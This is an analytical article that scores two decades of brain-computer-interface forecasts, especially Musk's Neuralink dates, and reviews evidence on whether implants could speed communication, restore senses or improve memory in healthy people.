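Forecasters have put dates on neural interfaces for decades, and many of those dates have passed. The table scores 20 such forecasts. Besides Musk, the forecasters include the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the American military research agency DARPA, the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, and a European research project called BNCI Horizon 2020. For an event that has happened, the error is:

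error = actual date − forecast date

"Late" means the event came after the forecast date. If the event has not happened, the error is a minimum, counted to 5 December 2026. For forecasts of a number of people, the last column compares the result with the target.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Retinal implants exist, but few blind people use them | 2019 | Correct | None |
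| Kurzweil | 1999 | People with paralysed legs routinely walk with nerve stimulation and robotic supports | 2019 | Not routine | At least 6 years late |
| 145 BCI researchers, median | June 2010 | BCIs for healthy users on sale | 2010–2015 | Already on sale | Forecast too cautious |
| 145 BCI researchers, median | June 2010 | BCI-controlled prostheses on sale | 2016–2020 | March 2026 | At least 5 years late |
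| Stevenson and Kording | 2011 | About 1,000 neurons recorded at once | About 2026 | More than 2,000 by 2019 | At least 7 years early |
| BNCI Horizon 2020 | April 2015 | Communication implant for locked-in people on sale | 2020–2025 | Not on sale | At least 19 months late |
| BNCI Horizon 2020 | April 2015 | EEG in mass-market computer games | By 2020 | Still a niche | At least 6 years late |
| DARPA | January 2016 | Implant that connects to a million neurons | About 2021 | Not achieved | At least 5 years late |
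| Musk | April 2017 | Neuralink product for severe brain injuries on sale | About 2021 | Not on sale | At least 5 years late |
| Facebook | April 2017 | Typing by thought at 100 words per minute, without surgery | About 2019 | Project ended in 2021 | At least 7 years late |
| Musk | July 2019 | First person with a Neuralink implant | End of 2020 | 28 January 2024 | 37 months late |
| Musk | February 2021 | Same event | End of 2021 | 28 January 2024 | 25 months late |
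| Blackrock Neurotech | November 2021 | Its implant on sale | 2022 | Not on sale | Almost 4 years late, at least |
| Musk | December 2021 | First person with a Neuralink implant | End of 2022 | 28 January 2024 | 13 months late |
| Musk | November 2022 | Same event | End of May 2023 | 28 January 2024 | 8 months late |
| Metaculus, closing median | January 2024 | Same event | 22 August 2024 | 28 January 2024 | 7 months early |
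| Musk | July 2024 | "High single digits" of people with implants | End of 2024 | 3 | Less than half the target |
| Musk | August 2024 | Implant user outperforms a professional gamer | August 2026 | No known case | At least 4 months late |
| Musk | January 2025 | 20 to 30 more operations | End of 2025 | 16 | 53% to 80% of the target |
| Musk | March 2025 | First person with Neuralink's vision implant | End of 2025 | Not yet | At least 11 months late |

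### Musk and the first human implant

Musk gave four dates for the same event, which makes it possible to measure his optimism. One way is to compare how long he expected to wait with how long he actually waited:

stretch factor = actual wait / predicted wait

In July 2019 he expected a first patient within about 17 months, but it took 54, or 3.1 times as long. The wait was 3.3 times as long as he forecast in February 2021, 2.0 times as long as he forecast in December 2021, and 2.3 times as long as he forecast in November 2022. His forecasts were therefore off by a similar proportion each time, although the error in months shrank as the event came closer.

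Musk attached conditions to some of these dates. *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) quotes him as hoping, in December 2021, for a first patient the next year, "pending FDA approval". Reuters later reported that the FDA had rejected Neuralink's application in early 2022. The agency's concerns included the lithium battery, whether the threads might move in the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue.

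At a company event on 30 November 2022, Elon Musk said that Neuralink would probably implant its device in a person in about six months (Vance, 2022, *Musk's Neuralink plans to embed coin-sized computer brain implants into human patients*). He wrote afterwards that the timing depended on the FDA. The FDA allowed the trial on 25 May 2023, just within the six months, but Neuralink needed eight more months to recruit a patient and operate, which Musk's forecast had not allowed for.

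Musk's dates may also have served as deadlines for his staff. A manager who wants people to hurry will name the earliest date that seems possible, rather than one with an even chance of being met. Vance quotes Musk telling his team, "We will all be dead before something useful happens." Former employees told Kahn and Vanian about intense pressure, and Tim Hanson, one of the founding scientists, spoke of a mismatch between the pace of engineering and that of basic science, which is slower.

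Correcting Musk's November 2022 forecast for his earlier delays would have made it only slightly more accurate. In the 40.5 months between July 2019 and November 2022, his forecast date for the first operation moved back by 29 months, so the date came only 11.5 months closer, or 0.28 months for every month that passed. At that rate, the six months remaining in November 2022 would have taken 21 months, putting the operation around the start of September 2024. That estimate is seven months too late, while Musk's was eight months too early.

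### How many people, and how soon

Neuralink also implanted fewer patients than forecast. Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025) reported Elon Musk's plan for 20 to 30 more implants that year, but ElonX's tally shows 16. Even if all 21 participants reported in January 2026 had received the implant by the end of 2025, Neuralink would have performed only 18 operations that year.

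Neuralink fell much further short of Musk's target of more than 1,000 people with implants by 2026. It has reached just over 30, about 3% of the target. On the last day of 2025, Musk announced that the company would start high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost fully automated surgery. Neuralink may have built devices that it has not yet used, but it did not need mass production for this year's estimated 10 to 20 operations.

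Musk's claim about gaming is harder to judge because he did not name a game or a test. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reports that he was "pretty confident" that someone with an implant would outperform a professional within a year or two, because the implant user would react faster. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first participant was still trying to beat the scores of its engineers, who used a mouse.

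In April 2017, Musk told the blog Wait But Why that people without a disability would be able to use a Neuralink device in about eight to ten years, or by about April 2027. He added that this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in disabled people. Neuralink's president now expects the first otherwise healthy recipient in late 2028 at the earliest.

Some of Neuralink's rivals were also too optimistic. Blackrock, which had long experience with implanted electrodes in research, planned to sell a system in 2022. Kahn and Vanian reported that Precision Neuroscience intended to apply for FDA approval in early 2023. The agency cleared the company's device in April 2025, and only for up to 30 days of use.

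### Facebook's typing by thought and Kernel's memory implant

In April 2017 Regina Dugan, who led a research group at Facebook, announced a project to let people type 100 words per minute directly from the brain. Facebook wanted to demonstrate this within about two years. Optical sensors on the head would detect brain activity that occurs just before speech, so users would not need surgery.

The difficulty was getting a fast, detailed signal through the skull. Light can measure blood flow in the brain, but this signal lags by a second or two, as it does with functional ultrasound. In that time, a person producing 100 words per minute would have moved on by two or three words. Facebook hoped to develop a faster optical method. Meanwhile, it paid for research at UCSF that used electrodes on the surface of the brain to find out whether speech could be decoded at all.

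In 2019 Facebook set the goal at 100 words per minute, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a word error rate below 17%. The UCSF team's 2023 implant reached the vocabulary target, but it decoded only 78 words per minute and its error rate was above the limit. No record-setting speech decoder has reached 100 words per minute, even with implanted electrodes. Facebook gave up its head-mounted device in July 2021 and turned to the wristband, with which new users write at about a fifth of the speed promised in 2017.

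The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson founded Kernel in 2016 with $100 million of his own money to build an implant that would restore memory, based on work by the neuroscientist Theodore Berger. Within about a year the company had dropped the implant, and it later developed headsets that measure brain activity with light. Johnson's plan had no firm due date, so it isn't in the table.

Research on the memory implant did make some progress. In 2014 DARPA began a four-year programme to develop an implant for people with memory loss from brain injury. With funding from the programme, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues reported in 2018 that well-timed stimulation improved word recall by about 15% in 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Neither the programme nor Kernel has led to a memory implant that doctors can prescribe.

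### What 145 researchers expected in 2010

The best early survey was done at an international brain-computer interface (BCI) meeting in Asilomar, California, in June 2010. Nijboer, Allison and colleagues asked attendees when four types of BCI would come on the market (*A Preliminary Survey on the Perception of Marketability of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)*). The options were "already on the market", three future periods and "never", and 145 of the 289 attendees answered.

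| Type of BCI | Period containing the median answer | What happened | Share who chose the right period |
|---|---|---|---|
| For healthy users | Within 5 years | Already on sale | 28% |
| To help disabled people communicate or control devices | Within 5 years | Already on sale | 17% |
| Prostheses, such as a robotic arm | 6–10 years | NEO's glove, after almost 16 years | 34.5% |
| Therapy, such as stroke rehabilitation | 6–10 years | On sale by 2015, or earlier on a loose definition | 39%, or 10% |

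Most respondents thought products for healthy people were still in the future, although companies such as NeuroSky and Emotiv were already selling EEG headsets. Many hadn't heard of these products, and others didn't accept them as BCIs. Nijboer's fuller account of the survey quotes a respondent who called the existing headsets crude and said the device researchers had dreamed of, an EEG headset that controls a computer in many dimensions, was at least ten years away. Sixteen years later, that device is still not a consumer product.

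Forecasts about therapy have the same problem. Clinics were selling neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain rhythms, well before 2010, though one respondent objected that being on the market doesn't mean something works. By April 2015 the Austrian company g.tec was selling a system for stroke patients that detects an attempt to move the hand and stimulates the muscles. The researchers who answered "already" were right if neurofeedback counts as the first product. If it doesn't but g.tec's system does, those who answered "within 5 years" were right.

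Nearly two thirds of respondents expected prostheses by 2020, which was too optimistic. Of the four types, prostheses depend on the most difficult technology. NEO's glove, approved in March 2026, moves the user's own hand rather than replacing it, so even dating the arrival of prostheses to 2026 is generous.

The survey didn't ask whether a device would need surgery, so its results are weak evidence about the timing of implants. Nijboer and colleagues noted this themselves and warned that people with the time, money and enthusiasm to attend a major conference might be unusually optimistic.

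Their comparison of sales was more informative than the dates. NeuroSky had sold about 1 million headsets, while g.tec had sold 30 to 40 of its EEG spelling systems. They concluded from this that optimism about products for healthy users was better founded than optimism about aids for disabled people, who are few.

In a keynote lecture at the meeting, cited by Nijboer, Zev Rymer argued that there would be no market for BCIs as long as people could control a prosthesis with their remaining muscles and implant recordings did not last. This forecast, which didn't depend on a date, has held up fairly well. NEO's approval is limited to people who cannot grasp, and its electrodes sit on the dura instead of in the cortex, where signals are more likely to fade.

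### The European roadmap for 2025

The European Commission funded BNCI Horizon 2020, a project in which 12 European universities, clinics and companies wrote a roadmap for BCI research. The project held a retreat with more than 60 experts, almost a third of them from companies, and collected over 50 possible applications. It also sent a questionnaire to 3,291 researchers. The questionnaire asked them to suggest a promising application and to imagine future breakthroughs (van Steensel, Real and colleagues, 2015, *Contribution to roadmap*). These questions produce ideas but don't measure how likely the researchers thought each one was.

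*Evolution of BNCI industry towards 2020 and transfer of technology* (Otal, Ortner and colleagues, 2015) classed the time to market for 15 of the applications as short-term (less than five years), mid-term (five to ten years) or long-term (more than ten years). Thirteen were short-term or mid-term, so those 13 should have reached the market by April 2025.

Some forecasts were easy to get right because research tools and stroke rehabilitation systems were already on sale in 2015, and the FDA had approved an implant that detects and suppresses seizures two years earlier. The roadmap was most wrong about products that needed a new implant or a new mass market. It forecast an implant for people who are completely locked in (conscious but unable to move or speak) in five to ten years, and nobody sells one yet.

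The forecast about games was further off. In 2015, Otal and colleagues expected EEG games in less than five years, for a market of more than 10 million Europeans. They suggested that a BCI controller backed by a console maker could sell like Microsoft's Kinect motion sensor, which had sold more than 24 million units. In 2024, the EEG researchers surveyed by Mushtaq and colleagues put wide adoption in gaming about 20 years away, around 2044.

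The project's members wrote that a gaming device had to be affordable for every family, and they worried that inexpensive, unreliable "toy" BCIs would disappoint the public. But the dates they forecast for the market didn't give companies enough time to solve these problems.

*BNCI Horizon 2020* (Brunner, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2015) identified two real demands that other technologies met first, without a sensor on the head. It expected BCIs to call for help automatically when an elderly person had an emergency. In 2018, Apple added fall detection to its watch, using motion sensors. The roadmap also described smart glasses that people would control discreetly with mental commands. Smart glasses with discreet control went on sale ten years later, but they used a wristband that reads muscle signals.

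The roadmap was too cautious about at least one function. It estimated that spinal cord stimulation to restore reaching and grasping was more than ten years away, and assumed it would use an implant. The FDA authorised a stimulator for hand function in December 2024, slightly less than ten years after the roadmap, and its electrodes sit on the skin of the neck.

The roadmap's overall vision was much too optimistic. *Graz University creates brain-computer interfaces strategy* (Horizon 2020 Projects) summarised it as a broad range of brain-controlled applications that would be standard in medical treatment, therapy and personal health monitoring by 2025. The roadmap was partly meant to attract money. Bauernfeind, Brunner and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Roadmap* that it would support the European Commission's funding decisions and the continued dominance of European research groups. That goal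 gave them little reason to predict that a technology would take 25 years.

Kurzweil was not seeking a grant, and his record in this area is mixed. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he correctly predicted that by 2019 retinal implants would exist but only a small share of blind people would use them. About 350 people received the best-known device, and its maker stopped producing it in 2019. He wrongly predicted that by the same year people with paralysed legs would routinely walk and climb stairs with the help of nerve stimulation and robotic supports.

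### The median on Metaculus

Jgalt's Metaculus question on when Neuralink would first implant a device in a human opened on 26 January 2022 and attracted 110 forecasters. Their closing median was 22 August 2024, about seven months after the operation took place on 28 January 2024.

How bad that error is depends on when the forecasters made their prediction. Naming August 2024 in January 2022 would have been a very good forecast, since it implied a wait of 31 months and the actual wait was 24. By January 2024, the same prediction was poor, because the FDA had allowed the trial eight months earlier and Neuralink had been recruiting since September 2023.

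The crowd's closing median was within two weeks of the date you get by correcting Musk's forecasts for their past slippage. This suggests that forecasters did not simply repeat his dates but had learned to discount them, and did so slightly too much. The closing median alone is not enough to tell whether the crowd did better than Musk over the two years. A fair test would compare the crowd's median with Musk's forecast on dates fixed in advance, for example 24, 12 and 6 months before the event.

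### Counting neurons

Stevenson and Kording used no opinions at all. They collected 56 studies from five decades and found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at the same time had doubled about every 7.4 years. They projected the trend forward:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^((t − t₀) / T)

N₀ is the number of neurons in the starting year t₀, and T is the doubling time. On this trend, they expected recordings to reach about 1,000 neurons some 15 years later, which implies about 250 in 2011 and 530 in 2019.

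In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported recording more than 2,000 neurons at once in mice, using eight Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with hundreds of contacts each. Growth from 250 to 2,000 neurons in eight years is three doublings, or one every 2.7 years. This is faster than the old trend partly because it compares a record with a trend line through many studies, but the new kind of probe also clearly broke that trend.

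Optical imaging has recorded even more neurons than electrodes have. In 2021 Jeffrey Demas and colleagues imaged about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse. The method requires genetically modifying neurons so that they glow when active, and it captures slower signals than electrodes do.

DARPA's Neural Engineering System Design programme also aimed for a million neurons, but with a human implant of no more than one cubic centimetre. DARPA announced the programme in 2016 and funded six teams from 2017 for about four years. Growing from 250 neurons to a million takes 12 doublings, which is about 89 years at the 2011 rate and about 32 at the faster rate, so judged by the trend, the goal was extremely ambitious. Paradromics, one of the six teams, implanted its first long-term device in a person in June 2026, with 421 channels.

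DARPA sets such goals to push research, and missing one doesn't make a programme a failure, but a reader who takes the goal as a forecast will expect far too much. The trend line, by contrast, underestimated what scientists could record from mice, and it doesn't show when a company could safely put the same number of electrodes into a person.

### Do the errors run one way?

Sixteen of the 20 forecasts in the table were too optimistic, putting the event too early or the number too high. Three were too cautious and one was correct. Musk made nine of the 16, and four of those were about the same event. Without his forecasts, seven were too optimistic and three too cautious, a much weaker tilt towards optimism.

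The way people collect old forecasts makes them look more over-optimistic than they were. Journalists remember a billionaire's missed deadline better than a company that met its schedule. Sceptics are also hard to score because they rarely give dates. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Kahn and Vanian in 2022 that the FDA was unlikely ever to approve implants for healthy people. Events have not contradicted him so far, but his forecast has no date by which it could be judged correct.

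Lists of forecasts made before the outcomes were known avoid most of this selection. The median forecast in the 2010 survey was too cautious about two types of BCI and too optimistic about prostheses. Whether it was right about therapy depends on the definition used. The European roadmap also has errors in both directions. On both lists, though, forecasts for products that did not yet exist and needed an implant were mostly too early.

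Forecasts of technical feasibility have generally been more accurate than forecasts of sales. Musk's dates for the first operation were wrong by a factor of two to three, but the operation did happen. His forecasts of patient numbers were less accurate the further ahead he looked. Actual numbers reached at least half of his target for 2025 but 3% of his target for 2026. A demonstration has to succeed only once, whereas a delay at any step between approval and purchase holds up sales.

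Facebook and DARPA set purely technical goals and missed them because they needed a sensor that did not exist. NeuroSky's million headsets were a commercial success, but most researchers at Asilomar had not noticed. Headsets need neither surgery nor proof of a medical benefit, so their success is a poor guide to how well implants will sell.

In September 2025, DJ Seo forecast that an otherwise healthy person would get a Neuralink in three to four years. If that forecast slips by the same factors as Musk's, 2.0 to 3.3, the wait becomes 6 to 13 years, which puts the date between 2031 and 2038. Those factors come only from Musk's guesses about one event, and Neuralink now has a working device and experienced surgeons. The early end of the range is therefore more plausible than the late end, unless regulators refuse to allow such an operation at all.

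## Would an implant make a healthy person better at anything?

Forecasts of enhancement mostly assume that a direct link to the brain would let healthy people give commands faster than they can by hand or voice, or take in knowledge without studying it. Almost all the evidence on both ideas comes from patients.

### How much can a person express per second?

An information rate measures how fast a person can make choices that change the result of a task. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, told The Transmitter that it can be thought of as the number of binary decisions someone can make in a second. A choice between two equally likely options is worth one bit, and a choice among eight is worth three.

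To test cursor control, researchers highlight one square in a grid at random and ask the person to select it, again and again. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, calculated the rate as:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, E the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. The formula subtracts errors because a person who hits the wrong key has to make an extra selection to delete it. With eight squares and one net correct selection per second, the rate is 2.8 bits per second. The three participants averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second.

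For text, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the predictability of English. Readers can usually guess the next letter, so each letter adds only about one bit, an estimate that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. With five letters to a word:

R ≈ (words per minute × 5 × 1 bit) / 60

Twelve words per minute is therefore about one bit per second. The table uses this conversion for both healthy people and people with implants. It ignores errors, which makes the implants look better than they are.

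| Method | User | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Healthy person, at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |
| Keyboard | Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speech implant | Casey Harrell, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Keyboard | Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Typing implant | Fastest Neuralink participants | 40 | 3.3 |
| Phone keyboard | Healthy person | 36 | 3.0 |
| Typing implant | Faster of two BrainGate participants | 22 | 1.8 |
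| Meta's wristband | New users | 20.9 | 1.7 |
| Mouse | Healthy person | – | 8–10 |
| Cursor implant | Neuralink's best results | – | Just over 10 |
| Cursor implant | Harrell | – | 2.9 |

The average typing speed comes from a Finnish study of 168,000 people, which Zimmer (2024) describes in the New York Times. The mouse and Neuralink typing figures come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a fan site's account of a company update. It reports that several participants have exceeded the normal range for a mouse, one of them within a week of starting. Neuralink compared its participants' best results with an ordinary range for healthy users, so the best implant users have probably matched healthy people using a mouse. A healthy person who already has a mouse would therefore gain no speed.

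Harrell's speech implant produces text slightly faster than the average person types but at about a third of the speed of talking, so a healthy person could write faster by dictating.

Words per minute can also be a misleading measure because it ignores how many words or phrases a system chooses from. The fastest result listed in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) is 90.9 words per minute, from a system that recognised 50 fixed phrases. Choosing one phrase out of 50 conveys only 5.6 bits, however long the phrase is. If the phrases averaged five words, the rate was about 1.7 bits per second. The same system reached only 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, but it conveyed up to 4 bits per second.

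### Is there a limit of ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister argue that the brain limits the speed of human communication more than the hands or mouth do. They calculated information rates for tasks that depend very little on movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. Identifying the cube's arrangement takes 65 bits, and a recent record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10.

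The eye, by contrast, can capture more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain discards nearly all of this information and handles one deliberate task at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

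Data from Pandarinath's team fit this view. One participant typed 31.6 correct characters per minute when she copied sentences, but 24.4 when she answered questions in her own words on the same keyboard. Thinking of what to say probably slowed her down. But the team also asked her to keep her hands as still as possible while she answered, which may also have affected her speed.

The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. Much of the gap between 39 for speech and 13 for listening comes from assumptions about context. The speech figure assumes that listeners know only the preceding syllable, so it overstates how unpredictable the next one is.

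Another critic, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, told Zimmer that the rate would be vastly higher if the calculation included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which include typing and instructing a computer.

Paradromics puts a number on the body's needs. In Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, the company divides the body into 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second:

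14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation assumes that every joint could jump to any position at any moment, so even someone standing still would score 465. A person's posture is highly predictable from their posture a tenth of a second earlier, just as the next letter of a word is predictable from the letters before it, so the true rate must be much lower.

Paradromics's better argument is about experience. The company imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball left or right depending on the picture shown. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, which would convey the same single bit but take away the fun. This is a good reason to give patients implants with many channels, but it does little to support enhancement, because a healthy player can already throw the ball. Paradromics also accepts that more sensory input is unlikely to make people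 think faster if the 10-to-50-bit range is right.

The brain might form plans much faster than the body can carry them out, and nobody would have seen this because every experiment so far has relied on ordinary behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, calls the size of any such hidden stream of plans an empirical question, but thinks a very fast one is unlikely because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed.

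### What would a megabit link carry?

In an August 2024 interview (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the record "by orders of magnitude" and might reach a megabit per second in about five years. Reaching that speed by August 2029 from today's 10 or so bits per second would take almost 17 doublings, or one every two months.

A megabit per second of English text would be about 200,000 words, or two long novels, every second, which is faster than anyone can compose or read. Musk's prediction therefore makes sense only as a statement about the equipment's data rate.

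Jiang separates three quantities that claims about implant speed mix up: the raw data an implant records, the brain states a decoder can tell apart, and the messages a person chooses and confirms. Raw data already exceed a megabit per second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the brain states a decoder can tell apart, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and identified the tones from activity in their auditory cortex. Because a computer chose the tones, the test shows how much the implant can pick up, not how fast a person could send messages.

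More electrodes would still help, because extra channels would mean fewer mistakes and less recalibration. Jiang points out that the brain spreads the relevant activity over many noisy cells, so reliably recovering even a slow stream of commands can require a great deal of raw data. The confirmation step will still be needed, however, since a decoder may also pick up words that a person reads, imagines or decides not to say. Harrell corrected 23,566 sentences by hand, changing about one word in eight.

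### What can implants put into the brain?

Sensory implants have improved since Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every recipient of a retinal implant remained legally blind. In October 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of PRIMA, a chip 2 millimetres wide that surgeons place under the retina. The 38 participants had lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. Glasses with a camera project an infrared image onto the chip, whose 378 pixels stimulate the surviving cells. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart, with help from the camera's zoom. That is a large benefit for someone who could no longer read, but the chip has far fewer pixels than the millions of light-sensitive cells in a healthy eye.

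Implants in the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. Michael Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) found that stimulating several electrodes at once did not make people see a recognisable shape. When the team activated the electrodes one after another to trace a letter, participants could recognise it. One blind participant identified up to 86 shapes a minute. If each were a letter, that would be about 17 words a minute, compared with about 240 for ordinary reading.

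Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that 10,000 electrodes might produce the equivalent of a megapixel image, and that implants could eventually surpass the eye and show people infrared or radar. Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton (2024) simulated what an implant user would see and found that even 45,000 electrodes would give a blurry picture, because each one activates many cells with different roles. A healthy person can already see infrared through night-vision goggles, which convert it to visible light.

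Artificial touch can help paralysed volunteers grasp faster with a robotic hand. When Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave it to one man, his median time for a grasping task fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. In 2025 Giacomo Valle and colleagues used patterns of stimulation to make two participants feel edges and movement across the skin. The sensations are still much coarser than natural touch.

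In 2002, in one of the few experiments in a healthy person, the engineer Kevin Warwick had surgeons place 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm for about three months. Ultrasonic sensors controlled the stimulation, and with his eyes covered he could judge how close objects were. This gave him a new sense, though a vibrating band on the skin could carry the same signal.

### Why is a skill harder to write than a movement is to read?

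A cursor decoder is comparatively easy to train because the researchers know what the user is aiming at and the output is only two numbers.

To give someone a skill through an implant, engineers would need to know which connections between neurons to change, and these differ from person to person. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If learning the piano changed only one in every 100,000, that would still be a billion. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and each affects many cells at once.

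Jiang goes further, arguing that a pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of the hands, how the keys feel, and years of correcting errors by ear. Copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another would therefore fail unless the second person's body and senses matched the first's. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice, for example by giving richer feedback, but could not replace it.

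Even small changes in how an implant responds to brain activity can be hard to learn. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues changed the link between brain activity and cursor movement for monkeys with implants. The monkeys adapted within hours when the new link used combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but did much worse when it required unfamiliar combinations.

Jiang leaves aside facts and sentences, which don't depend on a body but are still hard to encode. Two people who know that Paris is the capital of France don't store the fact in matching sets of neurons, so there is no common format for sending it. Engineers could avoid this by making a person see letters or feel a code on the fingers, but they would then have to read the message, probably more slowly than on a screen.

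In a 2019 experiment in direct communication between brains, a University of Washington team connected groups of three people who played a game similar to Tetris. Two of them could see the whole game, and EEG picked up their decision on whether to rotate a block. The third person received the decision through magnetic pulses, which produced a flash of light for "yes" and no flash for "no". The groups were right about 81% of the time. Each message carried one bit of information, which the senders could have conveyed without the equipment.

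### Can stimulation improve memory and attention?

Memory is the most promising case for enhancement through stimulation, because a stimulator might improve the process of remembering without having to supply the memories themselves. Nearly all the experiments took place in hospitals, with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures.

The best-known project is the hippocampal memory prosthesis, which grew out of Theodore Berger's work. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded cells in two of its regions, CA3 and CA1, while patients looked at an image and then, after a delay, picked it out from several others. They fitted a mathematical model to predict CA1 activity from CA3 activity on successful attempts. When they stimulated CA1 with the predicted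 pattern, patients' short-term performance improved by 37% and their later recognition by 35%.

This method strengthens whatever the patient is trying to remember. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues, from the same group, tried something closer to writing a memory. They gave 14 patients a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvement came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, which suggests that a healthy person might gain little.

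The table compares other experiments, led by Nanthia Suthana, Joshua Jacobs, Youssef Ezzyat, Cory Inman, Michael Kahana and Maya Geva-Sagiv.

| Lead researcher and year | Patients | Stimulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suthana, 2012 | 7 | Entorhinal area, next to the hippocampus, while learning routes in a virtual city | Shorter and quicker routes |
| Jacobs, 2016 | 49 | Entorhinal area or hippocampus, while learning places or words | Worse memory |
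| Ezzyat, 2018 | 25 | Side of the temporal lobe, only when software predicted a lapse | 15% better word recall |
| Inman, 2018 | 14 | Amygdala, for one second after an image | Better recognition the next day |
| Kahana, 2023 | 8, with brain injuries | Side of the temporal lobe, only when software predicted a lapse | 19% better word recall |
| Geva-Sagiv, 2023 | 18 | Front of the brain during sleep, in time with slow waves deeper in the brain | Better recognition; no benefit when badly timed |

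Jacobs's larger study contradicts Suthana's smaller one, although both teams stimulated the same area. Small differences in electrode placement may matter, for example by changing whether the current reaches cell bodies or the fibres between them. The earlier result may also have been due to chance, since Suthana's team tested only seven people.

Ezzyat and Kahana got their results with closed-loop stimulation, in which a computer uses the patient's brain activity to decide when to stimulate. Software first learned what each patient's brain activity looked like just before they remembered or forgot a word, then delivered a pulse only when forgetting seemed likely. Ezzyat's team had found in 2017 that stimulation improved memory when the brain was in a poor state for learning and worsened it when the brain was in a good one. People with good memories presumably spend more time in the good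 state, so stimulation would help them less and be more likely to make their memory worse.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. With a 15% improvement, someone who normally remembers 4 words from a list of 12 would remember 4.6. Ordinary training can do far more. Martin Dresler and colleagues (2017) taught healthy people to imagine the words on a list placed along a familiar route, a technique that memory champions use. After six weeks of practice, they remembered about 62 of 72 words, up from about 26. The technique helps people remember lists and doesn't improve memory in general, but the implant experiments also mostly tested lists and pictures.

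There are fewer experiments on attention. In 2023 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues stimulated the central thalamus, which helps keep the brain alert, in five people with lasting problems after a brain injury. All five became 15% to 52% faster at a test that involves switching between numbers and letters. In 2019 Alik Widge and colleagues reported that 14 people with stimulators for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder responded faster on a test of resisting distraction when the device was on, without making more errors. Both studies suggest that stimulation can restore or support concentration, but it is unknown whether it would help a healthy person who has slept well to concentrate better.

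### Should people merge with AI to keep up with it?

Musk founded Neuralink mainly because of AI. He compares humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, which survive in a few small habitats because a more intelligent species took over the rest. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that Neuralink's long-term aim is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, for an AI communicating at terabits per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". He thinks a faster link would keep people involved, and suggests that they could provide the will or purpose that AI serves.

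Sam Altman, who later co-founded Merge Labs, argued in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge" that people and AI would come into conflict if they became two species competing for dominance, and that a merger was probably the best outcome. He wrote that the merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, which would not require a neural device.

The weak step in Musk's argument is from bandwidth to influence. Stating a goal takes very few bits. A 100-word instruction takes less than 40 seconds to say, and an AI agent can then work on it for hours. Doubling the speed of the instruction would save about 19 seconds. Checking the result takes much longer, and is limited by how fast a person can understand it. Musk expects that people with a faster link would become "far more verbose", and he grants that having to compress a thought may help people work out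 what matters in it.

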